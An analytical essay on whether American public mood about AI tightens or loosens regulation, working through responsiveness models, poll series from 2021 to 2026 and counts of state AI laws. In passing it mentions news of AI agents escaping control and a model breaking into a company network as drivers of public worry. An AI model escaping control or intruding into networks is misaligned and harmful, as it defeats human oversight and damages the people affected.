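# Does public optimism about AI loosen regulation, and does pessimism tighten it?

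## How public mood could change the rules, and how to test it

AI regulation includes the statutes, agency rules, enforcement decisions and court rulings that limit what AI companies may build or sell, or that require them to test their products, disclose facts about them and report accidents. Most of these rules are only a few years old, and pollsters have regularly asked people how they feel about AI for about as long. Political scientists have long studied policy responsiveness, the degree to which policy follows changes in public opinion. For AI, the common expectation is that rules will be stricter when the public is fearful and looser when it is hopeful.

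Recent American history fits that expectation poorly. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Yet federal policy turned toward deregulation in 2025. Republican senators proposed to stop states from making AI laws, a form of preemption (the overriding of state law by federal law or action). After the Senate rejected the plan, President Trump signed an executive order that December directing the attorney general to challenge such laws. The states moved toward more regulation, enacting 159 AI laws in 2025, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026).

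Public mood may have had little to do with either development, or it may have influenced state governments but not the federal government. Deciding between these explanations requires separating some things that news reports on "AI backlash" treat as one.

### Sentiment, support for regulation, salience, stringency

Public sentiment is how hopeful or worried a population is about AI, as measured by repeated survey questions. The most useful single number is concern, the share of people who say AI worries them more than it excites them, but it is a crude measure. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, point out that what people think about a thing, how they feel about it and how they act on it are different, and that answers depend heavily on a question's wording and its place in the questionnaire. It is therefore safe to compare answers over time only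 when they are to the same question, and few such series exist. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, knew of no comprehensive, long-running tracker of AI attitudes in the United States.

People can be hopeful about AI and still want more regulation of it. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll by the progressive project Navigator Research, found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Frequent users of AI were more hopeful than anxious, by 40% to 26%, yet 62% of them wanted more regulation, as did 57% of people who love the technology. The public could therefore become much more hopeful without asking for deregulation. Part of the reason may be distrust of the big technology companies rather than views of AI itself. *Ahead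 of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reports that this distrust runs across party lines.

Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or rank problems, regardless of which side they take. Navigator Research found that only 7% of Americans put AI among their top five priorities for the president and Congress in December 2025. By October 2026 the share was 21%, compared with 61% for inflation and the cost of living. A politician who ignored majority opinion on AI in 2025 was ignoring people who mostly had other priorities.

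A test should measure government action by regulatory stringency, meaning how much the rules in force, and their enforcement, restrict companies or impose duties on them. A count of laws is only a rough sign of it. A bill that Illinois legislators passed in 2026 obliges developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) to arrange yearly outside audits, and it probably adds more stringency than a dozen laws that set up study committees. A count can also rise when rules loosen. When Colorado's legislators scaled back their broad 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, a tally of enactments could have recorded the change as one more AI law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses a better but still coarse measure, the highest tier of instrument in each place: binding "hard law" in the European Union and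 South Korea, non-binding "soft law" in Britain and Japan, and a strategy document in India and Kenya. Neither measure captures enforcement, which an agency can relax without changing the statute.

### How opinion could reach the law

In the standard account, *Dynamic Representation*, Stimson, Mackuen and Erikson (1995) distinguished two mechanisms and looked for them in the House, the Senate, the presidency and the Supreme Court.

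One route is elections. Opinion shifts, some voters switch sides, and a new majority writes different laws. The shift need not be large. Erikson observed that in 2010 a swing of eight percentage points, about one voter in twelve, was more than enough to change party control of the House. For AI to work this way, though, voters must care about it and see a difference between the parties. The second condition may now hold. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, from September 2026, gave Democrats a significant advantage on the issue. The first condition almost certainly did not hold in 2024. If 7% of the public ranked AI as a priority at the end of 2025, very few people can have chosen a president on that basis a year earlier, so the administration's AI policy followed from an election decided on other issues.

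The other mechanism is rational anticipation, in which legislators who want to keep their seats estimate how voters will judge them at the next election and adjust their positions before it. This can work within months because nobody has to lose office first. It depends on how secure the politicians feel. *Political Representation and its Mechanisms* (2010), which covers Britain between 1976 and 2006, found that popular incumbents were less inclined to adjust. The Senate's 99–1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws looks like anticipation, but senators who cared only about the rights of their states would have voted the same way.

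Public opinion affects agencies and courts less directly, because most regulators and federal judges never face voters. But presidents appoint them, and legislators control agency budgets and can hold hearings, so a change of opinion that reaches elected officials can affect enforcement and eventually court rulings. This may take years.

Any of these links can fail. *The Quality of Democracy*, an essay on what its author calls the chain of responsiveness, lists control over information, unrepresentative election results and executive decrees among the ways governments avoid following the public's wishes. Decrees matter here because an executive order needs no legislative majority. Soroka and Wlezien (2004) argue in *Degrees of Democracy* that when several levels of government act in the same field, people find it harder to see what "government" is doing, and so send all of them a less clear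 signal. American AI policy is close to a worst case for this problem, because one level is loosening rules while the other tightens them.

### Causes that move mood and rules together

Suppose worry rises and strict laws follow. Mood may still have been a bystander.

**Incidents.** An incident, such as a chatbot harming a child or a model breaking into a company's network, can frighten the public and also give legislators a reason to act that doesn't depend on public mood. To separate the two effects, researchers can compare places that saw the same news but differed in mood. Security officials can also tighten rules without public pressure. Babwah Brennen notes that the Trump administration has restricted or delayed the release of some frontier models on national-security grounds, even while opposing state rules on such models.

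**Party control.** Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2025), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, describe early American AI policymaking as seemingly bipartisan, with partisan splits now forming. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, examined 385 state bills and found the most activity in younger, richer, Democratic-leaning states. They did not measure how worried each state's residents were, so their result does not show that worry is irrelevant. But anyone who finds that worried states legislate more has to show that this is not simply because those states lean Democratic.

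*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) links rising unemployment and inflation to less AI lawmaking. Hard times may also make people more pessimistic about AI, so a researcher who left out the economy could wrongly conclude that pessimism reduces AI lawmaking.

**Industry money.** Companies lobby, fund campaigns and advertise. They have the most influence on subjects that few voters follow, because legislators risk little by siding with them there. Industry money makes it especially hard to test whether optimism loosens regulation. In a boom, the public is hopeful and the industry is rich at the same time, so loosening that looks like a response to the hope may be a response to the money. Financial historians face the same problem with procyclical regulation, meaning rules that loosen in a boom and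 tighten after a crash.

**Competition between countries.** A government that fears falling behind a rival may loosen its rules regardless of how its citizens feel. A stated aim of the December 2025 order was American dominance in AI. Governments in such a race also tend to promote the technology at home, and this policy can itself make the public more hopeful.

### Three tests

The basic test of responsiveness is an equation that Soroka and Wlezien and others have used for government spending. With AI rules in place of budgets it reads:

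change in stringency this year = a + b × (last year's sentiment) + c × (other causes) + error

Sentiment can be measured as the share of people more concerned than excited about AI minus the share more excited than concerned. The constant a is the drift in stringency that would occur anyway. The number b is the effect being tested. If b is 0.1, ten extra points of net concern go with one extra point of tightening the following year, on whatever scale measures stringency. The other causes are those just listed, and c stands for a separate number, like b, for each of them. The equation uses the previous year's sentiment because laws take time and because the delay helps show whether sentiment or regulation changed first.

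In one variant, Soroka and Wlezien multiply opinion by a salience weight between 0 and 1, so the middle term becomes b × salience × sentiment. With b at 0.1 and net concern at 40, a salience of 0.1 gives 0.4 points of tightening a year, and a salience of 0.5 gives 2 points. The same mood can therefore have a much larger effect in one period than in another. They caution in a footnote that b captures responsiveness only "in a statistical sense", and that politicians and the public may both be responding to something the researcher left out.

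Asymmetry is a difference in size or speed between the effect of rising concern and the effect of rising optimism. To test for it, split the yearly change in sentiment in two and give each part its own number:

change in stringency = a + b₁ × (last year's rise in concern) + b₂ × (last year's rise in optimism) + c × (other causes) + error

The optimism term is zero in years when the public grew more pessimistic, and the pessimism term is zero in years when it grew more optimistic. If pessimism tightens regulation and optimism loosens it, b₁ is positive and b₂ is negative. If their effects are equally strong, b₁ and b₂ are equal in size but opposite in sign. If b₁ were 0.3 and b₂ were −0.1, a rise in pessimism would affect regulation three times as much as an equal rise in optimism.

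We cannot yet estimate b₂ from American data. In Pew Research Center's six readings from 2021 to 2026, net concern never fell by more than two points from one reading to the next, so there is almost no rise in optimism to study. Six readings also give only five yearly changes, too few to estimate the effect of worry alongside even two or three rival causes. For AI, the equations are mainly useful as a guide to examining cases, because they direct attention to what changed, in what order, and what else was happening. Evidence on rises in optimism has to come from other countries, or from finance, where there have been many.

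Persistence is how much of a rule change remains after the mood that accompanied it has passed:

persistence = (stringency once mood is back where it started − stringency before) ÷ (stringency at its peak − stringency before)

If rules stood at 20 before a scare, reached 50 during it, and stand at 41 once concern has returned to its old level, persistence is (41 − 20) ÷ (50 − 20), or 0.7. The formula works only if concern does return to that level. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, by Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, distinguishes opinion that cycles around a stable average from opinion that changes for good, and nobody knows yet which kind worry about AI is. Colorado's retreat isn't evidence about persistence either way, because legislators cut back their law while national concern was still high.

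### The thermostat

There is a further complication, and it can make a real effect of opinion look like no effect or even a backward one. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, proposed that people judge policy as a thermostat registers heat. They rarely have an exact level in mind; they have a sense of whether there should be more or less than there is. So a poll that asks "should there be more regulation?" picks up a difference:

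demand for more = wanted policy − existing policy

In the thermostatic response, public demand for more of a policy falls as government supplies more of it, because the gap between what people want and what they have shrinks. Wlezien tested this on American defence spending from 1977 to 1991, using the public's dislike of the Soviet Union as a stand-in for how much defence people wanted. Holding that constant, each extra 1% of real defence appropriations went with a fall of about 2.7 points in net support for spending more. For social programs the fall was 0.18 points, probably because people hear much less about those budgets. The response to AI rules may be closer to the one for social programs, at least for now.

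To illustrate the problem, suppose that the strictness the public wants and the strictness of existing rules are both scored from 0 to 100, and that legislators close exactly half the gap each year. Public opinion then fully determines what legislators do.

| Year | Wanted strictness | Existing strictness | Demand for more | Tightening by next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
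| 2 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 | 60 | 55 | 5 | |

Each year's tightening is half the previous year's demand, but a researcher who compares demand with existing strictness in the same year would miss this. In the first three years, demand stays at 20 while strictness doubles, so the public seems to have had nothing to do with it. Over all five years, the correlation between demand and existing strictness is about −0.86, as if legislators were defying the voters.

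Wlezien and Soroka (2019), in *Trends in Public Support for Welfare Spending*, found a real example of this flat stretch. American welfare spending rose over time while the public's preference for more of it stayed roughly level. If the public was responding thermostatically, the amount of spending people wanted must have been rising too.

An analysis should treat survey questions about feelings toward AI differently from questions about wanting more regulation. Concern about AI works like dislike of the Soviet Union, as a sign of how much regulation people want in total, whereas answers to "more or less?" already reflect that total minus the existing rules. An equation that uses concern therefore has to include existing stringency among the other causes. Without it, even the invented legislators above would appear unresponsive, because in year 4 the public wants the strictest rules it has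 ever wanted, yet tightening slows simply because most of it has already happened.

If public opinion works like a thermostat, demand for more regulation should fall as rules are added. But the share of Americans who want more regulation rose six points between December 2025 and October 2026, according to Navigator Research, during a year in which states passed over a hundred more AI laws. Under the thermostat model, this would mean either that the level of regulation people want rose faster than the rules did, or that most people had not noticed the rules.

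### What would count for and against

The claim that public mood changes the rules gains support if rules tighten after worry rises and not before, if b stays above zero after controlling for party control and incidents, and if the effect is larger where AI is salient. The evidence would be especially strong if, of two states with the same governing party and the same news, the more worried one passed stricter laws. Evidence that optimism loosens regulation would be a rise in optimism followed by looser rules in a place where industry's influence had not grown at the same time.

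The claim that public mood changes the rules loses support if rules regularly move first, if b falls to zero when party control is added, or if governments loosen rules while worry is high and steady, as Washington did in 2025. That episode is already a serious problem for the simple claim that public fear produces strict rules. It is less of a problem for a more limited claim, that opinion matters when enough people vote on it and otherwise leaves politicians free to follow their parties and donors. If the limited claim is right, federal policy should begin to move toward public opinion as AI matters more to voters. If AI becomes a leading issue for voters and Washington keeps loosening rules anyway, the limited claim is wrong too.

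## American opinion of AI, 2021 to 2026

Pew Research Center has the best American survey series on public sentiment toward AI. It has asked a national panel of adults six times since November 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The percentages below come from Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). Net concern is the share who are more concerned minus the share who are more excited.

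| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Net concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 1–7, 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 19 |
| Dec 12–18, 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 23 |
| Jul 31–Aug 6, 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 42 |
| Aug 12–18, 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 40 |
| Jun 9–15, 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 40 |
| Jun 22–28, 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 43 |

The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the start of August 2023. Over the same period, the share who felt both equally fell by ten points and the share more excited than concerned fell by five. ChatGPT had become public about two weeks before the December survey, so the rise covers the first months in which most people could try a capable chatbot. Pew asked the same question in online interviews both times, so a change in method doesn't explain the rise. Later changes have been only a point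 or two, which chance alone could produce, since the 2026 survey of 3,488 adults has a margin of error of 1.8 points either way.

If legislators respond to the level of public concern, rules should have tightened at a fairly steady pace every year since the jump in concern. If they respond to changes in concern, there should have been many new laws around 2024 and few afterwards. The states' 159 AI laws in 2025 fit the second idea badly, unless legislatures respond slowly.

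The only fall in net concern, two points between 2023 and 2024, is too small to test whether optimism loosens rules.

### A mild thaw that Pew's question missed

Gallup's results are slightly different. Each year since 2023, Gallup and Bentley University have asked whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 40% chose more harm in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also rose for two years, to 31%, then fell to 27%.

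American opinion of AI became less negative between 2023 and 2025, and Washington turned toward deregulation in 2025. I think this coincidence is weak evidence that optimism loosens regulation. A new president took office that January, and the states passed more AI laws that year under the same national mood. The change in opinion also reflected relief more than enthusiasm, since the share of Americans who saw more good than harm in AI was only slightly above its 2026 level of 9%.

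Age explains part of the difference between the two series. Pew's flat national line hides two large movements in opposite directions, which show up in the breakdown that Pew Research Center published in August 2026 (percent more concerned than excited):

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
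| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Adults under 30 were the least worried group until 2025, but a majority of them are now worried. Among people aged 50 to 64, the worried share fell from 59% to 47%. Margins of error are wider for a single age group than for the whole sample, but three consecutive falls are hard to attribute to chance. The excited share of this older group barely changed, from 7% in 2023 to 8% in 2026, so the shift was mainly to the "equally both" answer.

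Gallup, like Pew, finds young Americans becoming more negative about AI. Among those under 30, the share who see more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026, so their opinion was already worsening when the country as a whole was least worried. The evidence on older people is less consistent. Since 2020, Research!America, a group that campaigns for health research, has asked people to choose between a statement about AI's potential and one about its risks. The share choosing the risk statement has grown in every age group. The question offers no middle answer on the balance of the two, which is the kind of answer that Pew's respondents aged 50 to 64 moved toward.

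### What else moved after 2023

**Jobs.** Pew found that 71% of adults in 2026 expected AI to lead to fewer American jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%. Gallup asked about the next ten years and found 73% expecting fewer jobs in 2025 and 79% in 2026. YouGov (2026) found little change between September 2025 and February 2026, when 63% expected fewer jobs.

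Fear for one's own job is far less common. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. Many Americans expect AI to take jobs without expecting it to take theirs, which may be one reason such widespread worry long had so little influence on elections.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults, found that 49% use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. Pew changed the question in between, so the true rise may differ somewhat, but use of ChatGPT alone rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% in 2025 on a question whose wording did not change.

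Americans may not grow more comfortable with AI as they get used to it. In Navigator's polling, frequent users of AI are more hopeful than anxious, while people who rarely or never use it are more anxious than hopeful, by 58% to 11%. But if using AI caused the hope, the large rise in use should have made the country more hopeful, and it didn't. More likely, hopeful people take up AI first, or some other source of worry has cancelled the effect. Young adults are the clearest counterexample to the idea that familiarity brings comfort. People under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, yet 48% of adults under 30 expect AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

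Majorities of both parties want more regulation of AI, including 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans in Navigator's latest figures. Democrats have replaced Republicans as the party with less confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share with little or no confidence fell from 70% in 2024 to 61% in 2026 among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. The parties gave almost identical answers in 2024 about whether companies will develop AI responsibly, but by 2026 Democrats were 12 points more doubtful. The obvious explanation is the change of president, which means that people's trust in "the government" to handle AI depends partly on who runs it.

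### Autumn 2026, and the rise in salience

Worry about AI was widespread in the weeks before the November 2026 elections. The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September, and 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, while about half said the same of promoting innovation (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

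Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked more alarming questions and found more concern, with 73% of respondents at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. This result is useful because most polls ask about regulation without mentioning a downside. When offered several options for American AI companies, 47% wanted them to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

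International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) reports that 57% of registered voters in the Reuters/Ipsos poll thought the Trump administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, and 54% thought the same of Congress. It also reports that 84% saw AI as a threat to American workers, more than the 74% who said the same of competition from foreign workers. A Taiwanese account of the same poll, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), reports that opposition to the government's use of AI to choose military targets had risen from 49% in August 2025 to 57%.

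Polls disagree on whether the general mood darkened in 2026. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% said AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives, little changed from March. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports growing concern. People's overall opinion of AI may have been stable while they became more worried about particular dangers, after a summer of news about AI agents escaping control.

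The larger change was in how high a priority Americans gave AI. In Navigator Research's polls, the share who put it among their top five priorities rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, when it was level with crime and taxes. Most of the rise came within about two months, during a campaign and just as company leaders were publicly calling for a slowdown, so news and candidates probably contributed more than any gradual growth in worry.

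The rise in salience matters more than the small movements in Pew's table. Multiplying Pew's net concern by Navigator's salience share, as in the weighted equation, gives 40 × 0.07, or 2.8, for 2025 and 43 × 0.21, or about 9, for 2026. By this rough measure, the pressure on politicians about tripled, almost entirely because salience rose. If federal politicians start to move toward stricter rules, a researcher who looked only at sentiment would see almost no change that could explain it.

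Still, counting every top-five mention is a generous measure, and the 21% figure does not mean that a fifth of voters would change their vote over AI. *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (PBS News, 2026) reported that in the AP's poll of people voting in November, about four in ten named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, which left roughly three in ten for all other issues, including AI. The economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led Gallup's pre-election ranking, according to Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026).

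Voters also may not have known which party to reward. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. This is hard to reconcile with the Democratic advantage that Rasmussen Reports found the same month. If AP-NORC's result is closer to the truth, elections do little to turn worry about AI into policy, however much worry there is.

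### Do optimists want looser rules?

Most of Navigator's AI enthusiasts want more regulation of AI, and their share is only nine points below the public's. The argument that optimism loosens regulation usually assumes that people who like AI want less of it regulated. A 2025 study by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with American competitiveness, also found that the public wanted the United States to advance in AI and that majorities favoured government regulation.

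The assumption has some basis, though. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. They scored each person's support for slowing AI development and for banning advanced AI on separate scales from 1 to 7. They then used regression to estimate how support varied with each attitude while holding the other variables constant. They measured these links in standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely answers are spread.

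Of the three kinds of trust, trust in AI technology had the strongest link with support for slowing AI. One standard deviation more trust in the technology went with 0.37 standard deviations less support, compared with 0.27 less for trust in AI companies and 0.23 more for trust in government. When Bullock and colleagues added perceived risk, meaning how likely people thought AI was to harm them, the country or humanity, it had a stronger link than any kind of trust. One standard deviation more perceived risk went with 0.49 standard deviations more support for slowing AI and 0.59 more for bans. The link between trust in AI technology and support for slowing AI shrank to 0.18, and trust in AI companies no longer had a reliable link with support for bans.

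Enthusiasts want less restriction, but average support for slowing AI was 4.79, where 4 is neutral. Someone one standard deviation more trusting of AI than average, but otherwise typical, would score about 4.2, still on the side of slowing down. For rising trust alone to bring average support down to neutral, average trust in AI would have to climb from 3.9 to about 6.1 on a seven-point scale. This estimate treats differences between people as if they were changes over time, which is a large assumption, so it is only a rough guide to the size of the shift needed.

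With all the variables included, perceived risk has nearly three times the weight of trust in AI on support for slowing AI, and more than three times on support for banning it. This hints that, if populations behave like individuals, an increase in fear would raise demand for rules by more than an equal increase in trust would reduce it. But the evidence comes from a single survey, which asked about slowing and banning AI, much harsher measures than the audits and disclosure duties that legislatures mostly debate. People's views on policy may also shape what they say about risk.

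Bullock and colleagues' index of trust in government combines a question about trust with two about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, so it measures perceived competence as much as goodwill. Alone, the index has almost no correlation with support for either policy. The positive link appears only after they hold the other kinds of trust constant, and it doesn't carry over to changes through time. Democrats' confidence in the government's handling of AI fell by 20 points in two years, yet they still favor regulation more than Republicans do. People can want stricter rules and doubt that the present government will write them. This may be why 48% of Navigator's respondents put independent experts among those they most trust to regulate AI, against 33% for a new federal agency and 21% for AI companies.

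Opinion of AI also partly reflects how people feel about the economy and their own finances. Among Navigator's respondents who were uneasy about either, 23% were more hopeful than anxious about AI, compared with 44% of the financially confident. A recession could therefore worsen opinion of AI, and a boom could improve it, even if nothing changed in AI itself.

### Where the polls can't be compared

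Differences between pollsters are often larger than the changes they are trying to measure. Fox News found that 59% of voters thought AI was moving too fast in January 2026, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Pew found 63% in February, YouGov (2026) found 71% in May, and AP-NORC found 64% in September. Pew's figure is not directly comparable with the others because Pew offered a "not sure" option, which 16% chose, while the other three polls left almost nobody undecided. Among Pew respondents who gave an opinion, 75% said too fast, which would move the peak from May to February.

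The president's ratings on AI can mislead in the same way. AP-NORC found 67% disapproving in September and Reuters/Ipsos found 56% in November, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Approval also fell, from 31% to 26%, because far more people gave no view in the second poll. Among those who gave a view, 68% disapproved in both polls, so the 11-point drop in disapproval doesn't show a recovery.

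Small changes in question wording also affect results, even between surveys by the same firm. In the second week of August 2025, 32% of respondents to YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expected AI's effects on society to be positive. Days later, in another YouGov survey of about the same size, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 25% thought AI's benefits for society outweighed its drawbacks. This seven-point gap is larger than the fall since December 2022 in the share of Pew's respondents who were excited about AI.

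Pew's series has flaws too, though they probably matter little. The 2021 question described AI as computer programs that learn tasks humans typically do, and later versions dropped the description. This makes the 2021 and 2022 results harder to compare, but they differed little. Pew also began interviewing some panel members by telephone after June 2024. That could have hidden a small shift in opinion between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, in either direction, but probably not a large one.

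Sponsors can also bias a poll, because they choose the questions. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies, and its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows that they preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative. A forced choice shows which option people prefer, but little about how strongly they want it. Navigator's figure of 66% for more regulation is probably sound despite its politics, because a poll with a different sponsor and a different question got nearly the same result. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done too much or too little, and its *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% said too little, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. The only evidence for the six-point rise since December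 2025 is Navigator's own polling.

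## AI laws in the American states

State legislatures passed most of their AI laws after the jump in public concern that Pew Research Center measured between December 2022 and August 2023. This timing is consistent with legislators responding to public opinion, but chatbots spread across the country in the same months, and legislators might have wanted to regulate them even if the public had not been concerned.

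### How many laws, and who is counting

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes a yearly *AI Index*. The 2025 edition's chapter *Policy and Governance* covers state laws up to 2024, and the *AI Index Report 2026* adds 2025. MultiState, a firm that tracks state bills for clients, gives its own totals in *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*. New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which Babwah Brennen directs, keeps a third count.

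| Counter | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | 49 | 131 | 150 | – |
| MultiState | – | 99 | 144 | – |
| NYU (Babwah Brennen) | – | – | 159 | 109 by July 1 |

According to Stanford's AI Index, the states passed one AI law in 2016. The totals for individual states in the 2025 edition add up to 265 laws by the end of 2024, almost half of which passed that year.

States enacted more AI laws in 2025 than in 2024, by 15% in Stanford's count and 45% in MultiState's. Stanford counts a law only if its final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", which leaves out laws that use other words for the same technology. MultiState's wider definition includes laws on study committees, self-driving cars, facial recognition, budget items that encourage AI investment, and "sandboxes" that exempt companies from rules while they test products (*2025 Enacted AI Laws*,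 2025). MultiState still counts fewer laws than Stanford in both years, perhaps because Stanford's literal search also catches laws that mention AI in passing.

Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) counts only laws that affect private companies building or using AI, and finds 27 in 14 states from 2023 to 2025. Stanford, using a broader definition, counts 330 for the same years.

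NYU publishes its count each December, so there is no full-year figure for 2026 yet. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) summarises the 2026 sessions for a technology trade association. Nearly every state with an active session introduced AI bills, California enacted several on chatbots and digital replicas of people, and Illinois required outside audits of large frontier developers. If states enact 38 laws in the second half of 2026, as they did in the second half of 2025, the NYU total will be about 147, slightly below the 2025 figure.

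### Four states that meet every other year

That apparent dip is probably an effect of the calendar. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, a point that MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* makes about the 2026 session. Subtracting each state's total in Stanford's 2025 edition from its total in the 2026 edition gives the number of laws it passed in 2025. The four states account for 31. (For all fifty states the subtraction gives 151 laws, one more than Stanford's own figure, so the two editions fit together well.)

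The other 46 states passed 119 AI laws in 2025, down from 131 in 2024. By Stanford's count, then, all the growth in state AI lawmaking in 2025 came from the four states whose legislatures had not met the year before.

NYU counted 121 new state AI laws by July 1, 2025. If about 31 of those came from the four states with no session in 2026, the other 46 states had passed about 90. By July 1, 2026, those 46 had passed 109 new laws, about a fifth more. Only 29 states had enacted an AI law by July 2026, against 39 a year earlier, and Babwah Brennen suggests that federal pressure against such laws may explain the drop. But four of the ten states behind that drop probably had no session, and ten of the 21 states without a new law were still meeting.

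### Concern and laws, worked through

State legislators may be responding to the level of public concern about AI, to changes in that concern, or to the spread of AI itself. The table matches each year's laws with the last Pew survey before that year began, so that the opinion measured came before the laws it might explain.

| Year of laws | Net concern beforehand | Change since the previous reading | Laws (Stanford) | Laws without the four states |
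|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 23 | +4 | 49 | 39 to 49 |
| 2024 | 42 | +19 | 131 | 131 |
| 2025 | 40 | −2 | 150 | 119 |

A straight line through the 2023 and 2024 figures provides a test of the level explanation. Its slope is (131 − 49) ÷ (42 − 23), or about 4.3 more laws a year for each extra point of net concern. Net concern was two points lower before the 2025 sessions than a year earlier, so the line predicts 131 − (2 × 4.3), or about 122 laws. The 46 states passed 119.

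If the number of laws depends on how much concern changed, the same two years give (131 − 49) ÷ (19 − 4), or about 5.47 more laws for each additional point of increase in concern. Concern then fell by two points, a change 21 points lower than the previous one, so the prediction for 2025 is 131 − (21 × 5.47), or about 16 laws. Legislatures passed more than seven times as many, even without the four states. Laws could lag behind changes in concern by a year or so, but concern had been flat for more than two years when states passed their 109 laws in the first half of 2026.

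The effect of AI's spread on lawmaking is harder to test, because no survey has asked the same question about AI use every year. Pew's figure for ChatGPT use nearly doubled between 2023 and 2025, so if use drives lawmaking, the number of laws should keep rising. In the 46 states it fell in 2025 on Stanford's count, but MultiState's figures show a rise from 99 to about 113, even after subtracting 31 laws, and the first half of 2026 was busier again. The number of bills supports this explanation better than the number of laws. MultiState found about 635 AI bills in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025, while concern did not change. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) cites a different tracker that found 86 bills aimed at private companies in 2023 and 589 in 2025. The calendar again explains some of that growth, since many states start a new two-year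 session in odd years and legislators must refile their old bills.

The level explanation predicted the number of laws in 2025 to within three, but this is weak evidence for it. The line has two free numbers and was fitted to only three years, so it faced only one test, which it might have failed with MultiState's counts. Pew's six readings show only one real change, from a low level of concern to a high one. Anything else that changed in 2023 and stayed changed would fit as well, including the arrival of chatbots, news coverage and the money flowing into AI companies. Stanford's counts from 2023 to 2025 give only two year-to-year changes, so the larger one had an even chance of following the rise in concern by luck.

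The yearly figures show that concern rose before the large increase in laws. Most legislatures finish by July, so 2024 was the first full session after Pew measured the jump in concern.

Later public opinion may still partly reflect what politicians did. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites research suggesting that people tend to adopt the views of their own party's politicians on polarized issues. If AI becomes more partisan, it will be harder to treat public opinion as a cause of regulation that is independent of politicians.

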